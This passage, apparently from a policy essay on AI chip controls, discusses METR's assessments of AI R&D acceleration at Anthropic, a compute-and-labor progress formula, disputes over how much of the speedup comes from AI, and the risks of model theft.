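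Outsiders can't easily check whether companies use their lead to work on safety. The evaluator METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making its models more capable. Anthropic dropped that part before METR reached a conclusion, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A company also has to recognize when it needs to be cautious. Anthropic's policy sets an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed that threshold.

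### If AI does more of the research

Amodei's claim that a temporary lead could become a lasting one depends on AI helping to build better AI, which was mostly a prediction when he made the claim in January 2025. The best evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data, including results from unreleased models.

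METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Its main measurement, a combined score from many benchmarks, gave 1.9 times the earlier pace, which fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

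The effect of faster progress on the race depends on whether China speeds up too. Suppose a Chinese company starts level with Anthropic and continues at the old pace while Anthropic goes twice as fast. After a year, the Chinese company is where Anthropic was six months earlier, and it needs another year to reach Anthropic's current position. But if both companies double their pace, a tenfold shortage of chips leaves the same gap in ability as before, and the follower closes it in less than six months instead of 11.

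The number of chips each side has for research will affect which of these happens. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Research compute means the chips that researchers use to test their ideas, not the ones that train the final model. By this formula, a company with equally good researchers but a tenth of the research compute progresses about 35% as fast. If AI did all the research, progress would be only 10% as fast, because the researchers would also run on chips and the shortage would cut labor as much as experiments. A lead in chips would then be worth much more, though a rival could still copy some of the results.

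Tadepalli used the formula to dispute METR's 80%. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips, so some of the acceleration that METR credits to AI should count as the effect of extra compute. Dividing the 80% according to the formula leaves 44% attributable to AI. In *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, O'Shei (2026) accepts that AI tools bring practical gains but expects hardware to limit further acceleration, because engineers who write code in hours still have to wait for a cluster to test it.

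Both arguments strengthen the case for chip controls. If experiments are the bottleneck, a country with few chips can't make up for the shortage by using AI to write code faster. Tadepalli draws the related conclusion that governments that want to regulate AI should consider limiting research compute. Unlike export controls, such a limit on American companies would slow frontier development.

Estimates of the acceleration had been much lower months earlier. *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, since engineering is a small part of the whole. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Comparisons of released models, which put the best Chinese one about three months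 behind, could therefore miss a growing American lead.

Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. In that case, even a lead of a few months could determine who reaches it first. The extrapolation is a weak basis for policy because METR's range is wide and its measurements cover tasks with clear answers. But the possibility makes controls more valuable over the next year or two than over a similar period a decade from now.

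Such a lead also depends on keeping knowledge and models secret. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. The company evidently thinks its rivals could gain a good deal from knowledge alone. A rival could gain even more by stealing a finished model. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company met the security level needed to stop criminal gangs or dishonest employees, let alone a foreign government. A thief would avoid the cost of training but would still need chips to run the model at scale.
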